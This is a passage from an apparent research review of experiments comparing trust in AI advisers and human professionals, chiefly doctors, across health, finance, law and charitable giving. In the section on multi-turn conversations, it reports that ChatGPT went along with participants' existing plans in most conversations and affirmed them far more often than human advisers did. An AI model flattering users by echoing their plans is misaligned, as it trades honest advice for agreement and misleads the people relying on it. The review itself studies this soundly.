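At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19 percent did so in both the doctor group and the AI group, as did 23 percent of the group told that a doctor and an AI had worked together. If the AI label had reduced link-saving as much as it reduced people's stated willingness to follow the advice, about 12 percent of the AI group would have saved the link. But saving a link takes little effort, and people may have done it more out of curiosity than trust.

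*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found larger gaps in the United States. In July 2025, the researchers told 1,502 adults that some health advice came from a registered nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. Participants read scripted conversations and did not use an AI system, so the study tested ChatGPT's reputation rather than a particular model. On seven-point scales, they rated the human nurse as more competent than the AI nurse (5.60 against 4.82, d = 0.58) and more benevolent (5.39 against 4.76, d = 0.50). ChatGPT received similar ratings to the AI nurse, so a specialised title and medical training data did not noticeably increase trust. Both AI sources scored above the midpoint of the scale.

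Landrum and colleagues also varied how surprising the advice was. Some participants read advice most people would expect, such as cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol, while others read accurate but surprising advice, such as keeping full-fat dairy and eating fewer carbohydrates. The table gives the size of each effect in scale points.

| Comparison | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether the patient should follow it (1 to 4) |
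|---|---|---|
| Human nurse over AI nurse | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Human nurse over ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Expected advice over surprising advice | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The source and the content of the advice affected its credibility about equally, but content had nearly twice as much effect as source on whether to act on it. That ratio depends on how surprising the researchers made the advice, so it isn't a general law. Part of the content effect may also be caution. The penalty for surprising advice was largest in a scenario about chest discomfort, where the expected advice was to go to the emergency department and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux. A reader unsure which is right has good reason to prefer the emergency department, whoever recommends it.

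Both research teams excluded people who could not identify the source of the advice, including 137 in Reis and colleagues' second study. The gaps were therefore measured only among people who noticed and remembered the label, and may be smaller among people who skim an answer in a hospital's app.

### When people judge the text itself

Without labels, people may prefer what the AI wrote. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI's answers for accuracy. When 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time, no better than chance, but they were fairly confident in their guesses.

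Another 96 people rated answers without knowing the source. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, they gave the AI's more accurate answers 4.26, its less accurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. The gap between the AI's more accurate answers and the doctors' answers implies a d of about 0.4. Participants said they were about as likely to follow the AI's less accurate answers (3.85) as the doctors' answers (3.68), a difference that could easily be chance.

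The study, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025, is often cited as evidence that people will accept bad medical advice from a machine, and it partly supports that claim. But some of the answers it classed as "low accuracy" were doubtful rather than clearly wrong, because an answer fell into that category if one physician judged it accurate and the other three answered "maybe". The doctors' answers were also a weak benchmark, because HealthTap's doctors wrote terse, sometimes garbled replies that participants found harder to understand than the AI's. People may have been rewarding clear prose, which is reasonable to like but a poor guide to accuracy.

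In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues assigned labels at random, so an AI's answer could appear under a doctor's name. Among the 100 participants, the labels made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted the AI's accurate answers more if they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not raise trust in the less accurate answers, which may mean that participants noticed some difference in quality, but the experiment was small and tested many outcomes.

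### Stock forecasts and legal advice

In a classic finance experiment, *The Relative Influence of Advice from Human Experts and Statistical Methods on Forecast Adjustments* (2009), Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues asked people to forecast stock prices and then revise their forecasts after receiving advice. Everyone received the same figures, but some were told they came from a financial expert and others that they came from a statistical method. The advice improved forecasts in both groups, but participants discounted it much more heavily when they thought it came from the statistical method, which left their forecasts less accurate than they could have been.

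This was the opposite of what Logg and colleagues found when people estimated strangers' weights from photographs. The difference may be that the human in the stock experiment was an expert. People tend to favour a professional over a machine, but they often favour a machine over a random member of the public. Familiarity might matter too, because few people in 2009 had asked a machine for advice in ordinary language.

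In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues gave members of the public legal advice written by either lawyers or ChatGPT. Across three experiments with 288 people, participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. Those who knew the source were about equally willing to act on either, so knowing it seems to have removed ChatGPT's advantage. Unlike the readers of GPT-3's medical answers, participants could also tell the two apart slightly better than chance.

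These results don't support ranking medicine, finance and law by how much people distrust machines, because the studies span 16 years and used different human advisers, systems and outcomes. They better support a contrast between labelled and unlabelled advice. Professional labels helped the human adviser in medicine and finance, while unlabelled text helped the AI in medicine and law.

### Higher ratings, same decisions

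A live conversation gives people even more to judge than a written answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told people which kind of adviser they had and carried out the winner's decision with real money. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

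Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy (d = 0.92), more rational (d = 0.98) and more convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. These gaps are very large for this research and in the opposite direction from those in the medical label experiments.

| Study | What differed | Rating | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | Label | Reliability | 0.28 in favour of the doctor |
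| Landrum and colleagues | Label | Competence | 0.58 in favour of the nurse over the AI nurse |
| Shekar and colleagues | Text | Trustworthiness | About 0.4 in favour of GPT-3's more accurate answers |
| Maier and colleagues | Label, text and conversation | Trustworthiness | 0.92 in favour of ChatGPT-5.5 |

The last row does not show that people now prefer an AI to a professional, because the human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of charities. They typed an average of 65 words per conversation, against ChatGPT's 525, and offered fewer facts and reasons. ChatGPT also affirmed the participant's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers, and participants saw advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. Only 64 percent of those talking to a person believed that they were, though the preference for ChatGPT's advice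 was just as clear among those who did.

Even so, donations differed little between the groups. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of the differences was statistically significant. There is moderately good evidence that ChatGPT and the human advisers had the same effect, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT had no effect, since the data are compatible with it reducing donations by as much as £10.

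The advice itself explains much of this. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it went along with what the participant already planned, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Advice that matches someone's plan gives them no reason to change it, however much they trust the adviser. The weight on advice can't be calculated when the advice and the first answer are the same.

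The decision to donate also has no correct answer, so a participant could think ChatGPT well informed and still see no reason to defer to it about her own generosity. A patient with an unexplained pain, by contrast, has a question that does have a correct answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trust ratings can rise without any change in behaviour than that chatbots' medical advice has no influence. Advice can also change behaviour, as in an earlier experiment cited by Maier and colleagues, where advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI.

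### Whether following the advice is warranted

Preferring advice labeled as a doctor's is a mistake only if the AI's advice is as good as the doctor's. In the label experiments, the advice is equally good because the researchers made it identical. Outside the experiments, the quality of the AI's advice depends on the model, what the patient tells it, and how she understands the answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions,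 the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. Compared with them, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in roughly 43 percent of cases.

When given the full description, the models mentioned a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so only about 69 percent of the time, mostly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also failed to use much of what the models told them. Only about half of those who saw a relevant condition put it in their final answer, even assuming that everyone who named one had learned it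 from the model.

That second loss is a failure of calibrated reliance. About 34 percent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39 percent of those participants finally listed, so people picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. Similarly, Shekar and colleagues found that trust ratings for accurate and less accurate answers differed by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A label that made people trust AI more would probably have made them accept more of both its correct and incorrect suggestions.

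An OpenAI spokesperson told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems. GPT-4o is far behind current models, but it named a condition in 95 percent of cases when it had the full description, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. A newer model would need to be better at getting the relevant facts from the patient.

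In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of an AI built on Google's Gemini. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four were instructed to interview the user before reaching a final diagnosis, and were about 28 percent more accurate on average. For 517 users who had received a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, clinicians compared the AI's list of five possible diagnoses with lists from doctors who had read the same conversation. The AI's list was more likely to contain the correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56).

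The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not examine the patient or ask questions. Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, also scored the AI's list of diagnoses, not the user's conclusion. Their study is good evidence that interviewing patients can recover information that they would otherwise leave out. It doesn't show whether patients can pick the right diagnosis from a list of five, the step where many participants in the UK study went wrong.

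How well AI judges the urgency of a health problem has proved harder to measure. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, understated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. That figure came from only four case descriptions, each in 16 variants. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that objection by running one version of each case through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

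When the models had to answer with one of four letters, as in the original test, the newer models understated the urgency of the four emergencies 17 percent of the time. When they answered a more natural message in their own words, the figure rose to 50 percent. All of those understated answers still told the patient to get medical care the same day, but they counted as errors because the correct advice was to go to the emergency department immediately. OpenAI was right that the format matters, but more realistic questions did not improve the models' results. The test involved no real patients, so it can't show whether a worried person told to get care "today" would have gone to hospital.

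### Why the gap does not measure displacement

The label experiments compare how people judge a human and an AI at one moment. A gap such as the 0.40 points between ratings of the nurse's advice and the AI nurse's is compatible with displacement, independence and spillover, as is a survey finding that people trust doctors more than AI. Each participant also rated only one source, so nobody could shift trust from the nurse to the AI.

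Landrum and colleagues found the nearest thing to a sign of displacement among people sceptical of medical authority, who agreed with statements such as that they understood their health better than most doctors do. More sceptical people tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). The researchers suggest that AI may redistribute trust in health advice instead of simply eroding it.

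A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings, and the analysis was exploratory. A bigger problem for the displacement reading is that scepticism had no detectable relationship with ChatGPT's competence rating (−0.04). If sceptics had moved their trust from medical professionals to AI, they should have rated ChatGPT as more competent too, since it is the AI they are most likely to have used. They may just have liked something about the AI nurse. Even a stronger correlation would not show that anyone's trust had moved, because it would compare different people, some of whom may have distrusted doctors long before they had heard of chatbots.

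## Experiments that give people a human adviser and an AI adviser together

Researchers can test whether trust moves from one adviser to another by giving the same person two or more advisers and changing how one of them performs. Only a few of these experiments pair a professional with an AI, and the largest test of whether trust moves comes from research on the news.

### When one of several sources makes a mistake

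Dawson and colleagues ran three versions of an experiment testing whether people trust one source of health information more when another errs. In the first, the mistake concerned the safety of an invented food chemical. The second used a real case, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) questioned the value of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic and later recommended them. The third returned to the food chemical but told participants that all three sources shared their politics, so they could switch sources without turning to one with different politics.

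A comparison group in each version read about the Academy Awards. The table shows trust in each source on a scale from 1 to 7, first for the comparison group and then for people who read that the health agency had made the mistake.

| Version | Health agency | Hostile news site | Sports blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food chemical (787 people) | 5.10 → 4.71 | 3.24 → 3.15 | 3.95 → 3.45 |
| Masks (942 people) | 5.08 → 4.74 | 3.22 → 3.11 | 3.18 → 3.14 |
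| Food chemical, shared politics (1,222 people) | 5.22 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.00 | 4.55 → 3.96 |

After the agency made a mistake, trust in both the news site and the sports blog fell in all three versions, although three of the six falls are too small to distinguish from no change. Displacement would have raised trust in the news site, and perhaps in the blog. When the researchers pooled the versions, the agency's mistake lowered trust in the agency by 0.48 standard deviations, in the blog by 0.30 and in the news site by 0.16. A mistake by the news site also lowered trust in the agency, by 0.18.

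These measurements could have missed displacement in two ways. People might turn to the next-best source without trusting it more, but they gave the same pattern of answers when asked separately how likely they were to use each source. Trust might also have moved to a source not mentioned in the story, but Dawson and colleagues asked about at least 18 others, including newspapers, podcasts, friends and family, and none gained trust. The list included doctors in two of the three versions, so a health agency's error did not increase people's trust in doctors either.

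The evidence for spillover is weaker than the evidence against displacement. The researchers recorded their predictions about displacement in advance, but they added the idea of a general loss of trust only after seeing some of the results. Reading about any health source that misled the public may also make people wary for a few minutes, which reading about the Academy Awards would not. Spillover was strongest in the third version, which described all three sources as having the same politics and home state, so participants may have thought of them as related.

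Correlations in the same data suggest the opposite. In the mask version, the more people thought politics influenced the CDC, the less they tended to trust it (a correlation of −0.60) and the more they tended to trust the hostile news site (0.43). The correlations were weaker in the third version (−0.27 and 0.18). If people judged each source separately, their view of the CDC's politics should have had little to do with their trust in the news site.

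One possible reason for the conflict is that people draw different conclusions from a mistake than from a bias. The stories left the reason for the error unclear, so readers learned only that the source was fallible. But someone who decides that a source is serving a political side has a reason to view its opponents more favorably. The two results may also apply to different timescales, as Dawson suggests.

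The correlations might not reflect any movement of trust. People who already prefer the news site may call the CDC political because they dislike the agency. Republicans did see more political influence on the CDC than Democrats did (5.39 versus 3.65 on a seven-point scale), but the correlations were similar within each party, so party membership alone does not explain them. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how biased a source seemed, instead of whether it had made a mistake.

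The distinction between error and bias could matter for trust in doctors and chatbots. A patient who learns that her doctor misread a test is much like Dawson and colleagues' participants, and their results give no reason to expect her to trust a chatbot more. But if she decides that doctors prescribe pills to please drug companies, she may see the chatbot as free of that motive. That would be the kind of displacement the correlations might suggest, but no experiment described here tests it.

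### When an AI sees more danger than the radiologist

Patients more often discover that their advisers disagree than that one of them is wrong. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening scan had found a small lump. An adviser who measured the lump at 7 millimetres, which carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of cancer, recommended repeating the scan in six months. An adviser who measured it at 9 millimetres, which carried a 5 to 15 percent risk, recommended a more detailed scan immediately.

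Participants chose between waiting and having the detailed scan now. When the radiologist recommended waiting and the AI recommended the scan, about 48 percent followed the radiologist, compared with 63 to 65 percent in the other three groups. Following the radiologist meant waiting in three of the groups and having the scan in the fourth, so it helps to count how many people wanted the scan.

| What participants read | Chose the scan now | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) |
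|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist says wait, no AI | 37% | 4.57 | 7.45 |
| Both say wait | 37% | 4.55 | 7.55 |
| Radiologist says wait, AI says scan | 52% | 4.01 | 6.82 |
| Radiologist says scan, AI says wait | 64% | 4.63 | 7.58 |

A warning from the AI alone raised demand for the scan by 15 percentage points compared with the group in which both advisers said to wait. A warning from the radiologist alone raised it by 28 points, nearly twice as much. But participants rated the radiologist about 0.3 standard deviations lower when only the AI gave a warning, while their ratings did not seem to fall when only the radiologist gave one.

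Fear of a missed cancer can explain much of the difference in what people chose, even if they trusted the radiologist far more than the AI. Suppose a patient takes the middle of each risk range, 1.5 and 10 percent, and gives the radiologist three times as much weight as the AI. If only the AI reports the higher risk, her estimate is 3.6 percent. If only the radiologist does, it is 7.9 percent, still a medium risk. Suppose she also thinks that missing a cancer is 30 times as bad as having an unnecessary scan. She should then have the scan whenever the risk is above about 3.2 percent, so she should have it if either adviser reports the higher risk.

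This patient overrules a calm radiologist without losing any trust in them. The lower ratings suggest that some participants did lose trust, or at least resented being told to wait. Disagreement alone gives a patient some reason to doubt both advisers, and that reason is the same whichever adviser is more worried. But the ratings fell only when the radiologist was the less worried one, so participants were probably also reacting to the kind of mistake the radiologist might be making.

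People's general attitudes to treatment support this reading. About 40 percent of the sample were "maximizers", who tend to want everything possible done, and 19 percent were "minimizers", who prefer to do only what is necessary. Compared with people in between, maximizers agreed 0.82 points more with the radiologist whose assessment was more worrying than the AI's, and 0.47 points less with the one whose assessment was less worrying. Minimizers agreed 0.43 points less with the more worried radiologist but, despite preferring less care, did not agree detectably more with the calmer one.

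The asymmetry is hard to measure precisely because no group read about a radiologist who recommended the immediate scan without any AI. If such a radiologist would have scored 5.0 for agreement, the 4.63 in the last row would mean that the reassuring AI had reduced support for the radiologist. The safer conclusion is that people disliked waiting once someone had raised a concern, rather than that an AI can reduce support for a radiologist only by recommending more urgent action.

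Madanay and colleagues did not compare trust in the AI across the groups, so their results cannot show displacement. Their participants also only imagined a scan. A real patient would face its cost and the anxiety of a false alarm, and might know the person telling her to wait.

### When an AI catches the adviser's mistake

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants learned which adviser was right, unlike the imaginary patients, who never found out whether the lump was cancer. The researchers recruited 157 people online to play students planning their courses with a human adviser, using a series of screenshots. Some students picked a course they weren't eligible to include, and the adviser didn't notice at first.

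The researchers also varied who caught the mistake. In one version, the adviser found it by checking a rule book. In another, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check the schedule. In a third, the AI monitored the conversation and flagged the problem without being asked. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, and the students could not check the advice themselves.

When the human adviser made a mistake, participants rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence lower and were less willing to use the adviser again. Their trust in the AI was not detectably different when it had caught a mistake than when it had found nothing to correct. It also made no detectable difference whether the adviser had consulted the AI or the AI had intervened unprompted.

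Trust in the AI could have risen here for two reasons. The AI had shown competence by catching a mistake the professional missed, and if trust were scarce, it should also have gained some of the trust the professional lost. A rise would have been hard to interpret, because competence alone could have produced it. The lack of a rise is more informative, and fits independence better than displacement.

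The study could have missed a gain in trust in the AI, because only the 109 people in the versions with an AI could rate it. With that sample, it had roughly a one in four chance of missing an effect of half a standard deviation, and it would usually miss smaller ones. Kim and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. These moderately favour the hypothesis that how the AI was involved made no difference, but they do not establish that catching a mistake left trust in the AI unchanged, which is the result that matters most for displacement.

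People may also have learned little about the AI from watching it apply a rule, since most would expect software to know which courses a student can take. A chatbot that spotted a rare disease after a doctor had missed it might impress them more. The AI was always right when it intervened, so the experiment didn't test how its mistakes would affect trust in the adviser.

Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human adviser responsible for the outcome, no matter who fixes it. They infer this from trust ratings; they did not ask participants whom they blamed. On average, trust in the adviser fell most when the adviser worked alone and least when the AI monitored automatically, but these differences were not statistically significant. If larger studies confirmed them, an AI backup would protect a professional's reputation rather than undermine it.

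The low stakes limit how far these findings generalize. Nobody's degree depended on the schedule, the mistake did no harm, and participants spent about 17 minutes on a single exchange. A client who nearly lost a lawsuit because a lawyer missed a deadline would have stronger feelings about both the lawyer and the AI that caught the mistake. Repeated exchanges could also matter, since an AI that has caught five mistakes has given much better evidence of its reliability than one that has caught one.

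### How a second adviser changes the weight on the first

Repeated decisions also let researchers estimate how much weight people give each adviser. In the City Manager Game, which Liu and Sinchaisri designed alongside their theory of strategic advice, 69 people played city managers for 32 scored rounds as part of a university assignment. A typical task was to forecast how many applications a municipal grant programme would receive. Players made an initial forecast, saw one or two recommendations, then made a final forecast.

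The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert. They then estimated the weights that best described how players reached their final forecasts.

| Advice shown | Own first forecast | Enterprise AI | Personal AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | – |
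| Human expert | 0.45 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Enterprise AI and personal AI | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | – |

The human expert never appeared together with an AI, so the game shows how two AI advisers share influence, not how an AI and a professional do. It still shows the effect of adding a second adviser. Players gave the enterprise AI a weight of 0.65 when it was the only adviser and 0.37 when the personal AI was also present. They gave their own forecasts a weight of 0.35 in both cases, so all of the personal AI's weight came from the enterprise AI's share.

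Based on the weights players gave each AI alone, the averaging rule from economic theory predicts that a player who trusted the two AIs just as much together would put about 0.25 on her own forecast, 0.46 on the enterprise AI and 0.30 on the personal AI. The players gave their own forecasts more weight than that, as Yaniv and Milyavsky's students did, so a second adviser may reduce the first one's influence more than the rule predicts.

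These estimates are rough. Each row of the table rests on only two rounds per player, all players did the tasks in the same order, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the enterprise AI alone runs from 0.42 to 0.79. The ranking of the advisers also depends on the method. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead calculated the weight on advice for each player and averaged the results, the human expert came first with 0.44, followed by the personal AI with 0.41 and the enterprise AI with 0.38. The first method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the player's own forecast. The game therefore gives no good reason to think that people rely more on either the AI or the expert.

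In another part of the game, players had to type a code within a few seconds to get the personal AI's advice. They got it in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters and 25 percent when it had ten. Attempts fell less, from 54 to 42 percent, but many players tried the long codes and failed. Twenty of the 69 players never got the advice in these ten rounds, and three got it every time. The harder codes came later in the game, so boredom may have contributed to the drop. Still, a modest obstacle could plausibly halve the use of an adviser without reducing anyone's trust in it.

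Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a simple form of the counteraction in their theory. In some rounds they set the enterprise AI's figure as far above the correct answer as the personal AI's was below it, or the reverse. A player who averaged the two would have been exactly right. Players' final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9 units with counteraction and 30.3 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the error remained because players also used their own forecasts and did not weight the two AIs equally. A real adviser would do worse still, because the researchers set the figures using the correct answers, which a real adviser would not know.

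### Whether disagreement lowers trust in both advisers

In the theoretical example, an unresolved disagreement lowers trust in both the doctor and the AI. None of these experiments measured trust in both advisers after such a disagreement. Some measured changes in trust in the human, and others measured changes in trust in the AI.

In the radiology experiment, trust in the human adviser fell only when the AI's assessment was more worrying than the human's. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of trust in the human adviser, in a setting that did not involve cancer. Its 135 American participants had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. The doctor then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.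 Disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty, and those who saw more uncertainty trusted the doctor less.

Dr. Alex was a language model playing a doctor, which let the researchers give everyone a similar session. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, the effects of the second opinion appeared only among people who found him human-like. The researchers could not randomly assign people to find him human-like, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took the session. The study had 135 participants, so comparisons between subgroups are also imprecise.

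Disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who think machines are more accurate and objective than humans, as the model predicts. In the earlier example, disagreement lowered the patient's estimate of the chance that the doctor is reliable only from 0.9 to 0.82. If the patient starts at 0.9 for the AI too, both estimates should fall to 0.47. People who think highly of AI may therefore lose more trust in their doctors because they treat the AI's opinion as better evidence that the doctor is wrong, without thinking of trust as something to divide between the two.

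The model also predicts that agreement should raise trust, but the results are mixed. In the radiology experiment, an AI that agreed with the radiologist had no detectable effect on the radiologist's ratings, although the model predicts only a small gain for an adviser who is already well trusted. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' experiment, agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier, perhaps because people think a competent doctor should not need to ask. Real patients seem more positive. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, most participants reported that using AI had strengthened or at least maintained their trust in physicians, partly because the two were "pointing in the same direction". One participant, who had feared that a virus was causing their stomach pain, became readier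 to believe the doctor after an AI agreed that recent meals were to blame. These are self-reports with no comparison group, so it is hard to know how the patients' trust would have developed without AI.

The best evidence on trust in the AI adviser concerns how much people rely on it. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) paid people to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with a small bonus for accuracy. An AI suggested an answer for each review and was right on 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the judgement of another human worker who had read the same review.

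Participants who saw a second opinion followed the AI less, by 0.17 standard deviations when the other workers agreed with the AI on about three quarters of the reviews and by 0.28 when they agreed on only 30 percent. The model predicts this if people treat each disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, but it would also happen if they simply gave the second opinion some weight. Participants became less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their accuracy did not change significantly.

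The workers who disagreed with the AI most were poor guides. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so anyone who agreed with it on only 6 could have been right on at most 11, barely better than tossing a coin. Yet these workers reduced reliance on the AI more than those who usually agreed with it. A patient could similarly lose faith in a good chatbot or a good doctor because a badly informed second adviser kept disagreeing.

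Lu and colleagues then ran the experiment with 516 new participants and told some of them that the second opinions came from another AI. Participants' reliance on the first AI fell by similar amounts whether they were told the second opinions came from a person or an AI. They seem to have responded to the disagreement itself, since a human's disagreement should have reduced their reliance more than a machine's if they saw humans and machines as rivals. However, the human was an anonymous worker, and a doctor's disagreement might well reduce reliance more than another chatbot's.

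Second opinions may do more good when people ask for them. In a third experiment, 336 people completed the same kind of task, and some could request another worker's judgement. Those who did so at least once repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes than similar people who had no second opinions, and did not reject more of its correct answers. This happened only when the other workers usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may also be more careful in general, so the second opinions may account for only part of the difference.

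## What happens to trust in professionals when they or their clients use AI

The experiments so far mostly treat the professional and the AI as separate advisers. In practice, a doctor may run a scan through an AI system before giving a diagnosis, and a patient may then ask a chatbot whether that diagnosis makes sense. Either step can change how the doctor and the patient regard each other.

### When people learn that a doctor uses AI

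Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and showed them a short profile of "Doctor M", who had average experience in treating their illness. For one group, the profile did not mention AI. The other participants read that the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" either extensively, moderately or not at all when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments. Participants then rated how likely they were to seek the doctor's help, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

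The average was 0.63 for the doctor who used no AI, 0.50 when the profile didn't mention AI, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. Trust was also highest in the doctor who used no AI. The two groups whose doctor was described as using AI trusted the doctor less than the other two groups did, by about 0.8 standard deviations as a professional and about 0.7 as a person. Reis and colleagues found a gap of only 0.29 when they labelled advice as coming from a doctor working with AI.

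The choice of comparison explains part of this difference, because the doctor who renounced AI raises the average of the non-AI groups. AI use lowered the intention to seek help by about 0.24 relative to the two non-AI groups combined, but by 0.18 relative to the silent profile alone. Some readers of the silent profile may have suspected that the doctor used AI. If they averaged the two possibilities, a score of 0.50 implies that they put the chance of AI use at about 40 percent. Alternatively, mentioning ChatGPT only to rule it out may have made the doctor's independence seem like an advantage.

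Participants knew almost nothing else about Doctor M, so AI use probably mattered more to them than it would to a patient who also knows the doctor's manner, reputation and waiting list. The reaction was similar across age groups, education levels and political parties. It was weaker among people who often used AI, perhaps because familiarity reduces the distrust, or perhaps only because people who like AI use it more. Chen and Cui ran the experiment in June 2024, when a third of their participants said they did not use AI frequently at all.

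In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, people rated doctors from fictitious advertisements. They gave lower ratings even to doctors who used AI only for administrative tasks, according to Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings*. Fear of a wrong diagnosis therefore can't fully explain the distrust. Some people may see AI as a sign that a doctor is cutting corners or has little time for them.

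### Who decides first

The profile of Doctor M included how much the doctor used AI, but not how. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany that varied how a doctor used AI. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, including an emergency with a detached retina and a follow-up for glaucoma. In some versions, an AI system highlighted features in images of the retina, and the doctor made the diagnosis. In others, the system also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before making the final decision.

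In the first experiment, with 489 people, highlighting had no detectable effect on trust. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the doctor's decisions from 5.28 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output alongside the images or only after assessing them independently.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Willingness to follow the advice |
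|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights features, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlights features, seen after the doctor's assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

Participants trusted the doctor's decisions less than decisions made without AI only when the doctor saw the suggested diagnosis before forming a view. Highlighting raised trust in this experiment, whether the doctor saw it before or after forming a view. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and several wanted the AI to serve as an independent second opinion. Their concern was reasonable, because a second opinion is less useful when it shares the first one's errors.

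The doctors who assessed the images first also told the patient their view before consulting the AI, so the benefit may come from hearing the doctor commit to a diagnosis. A doctor who reached a diagnosis first but didn't share it might gain nothing. The participants were about 25 on average, and most were part-time students with jobs. Older patients, who are more likely to have glaucoma, might react differently.

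These results help explain why the American participants reacted so strongly. A doctor who uses ChatGPT for "deciding on treatments" sounds much like one who receives a diagnosis from a machine, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, unlike a system for analysing retinal images. The two studies also asked about different decisions. Avoiding an unknown doctor is easier than ignoring one who has just found something wrong with your eye. Every visit in the German experiments ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, and the way the doctor used AI affected participants' trust more than their willingness to follow the advice. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a similar result from Detjen and colleagues, whose participants trusted an AI's reading of a mammogram less than a doctor's but were still willing to have the biopsy it recommended.

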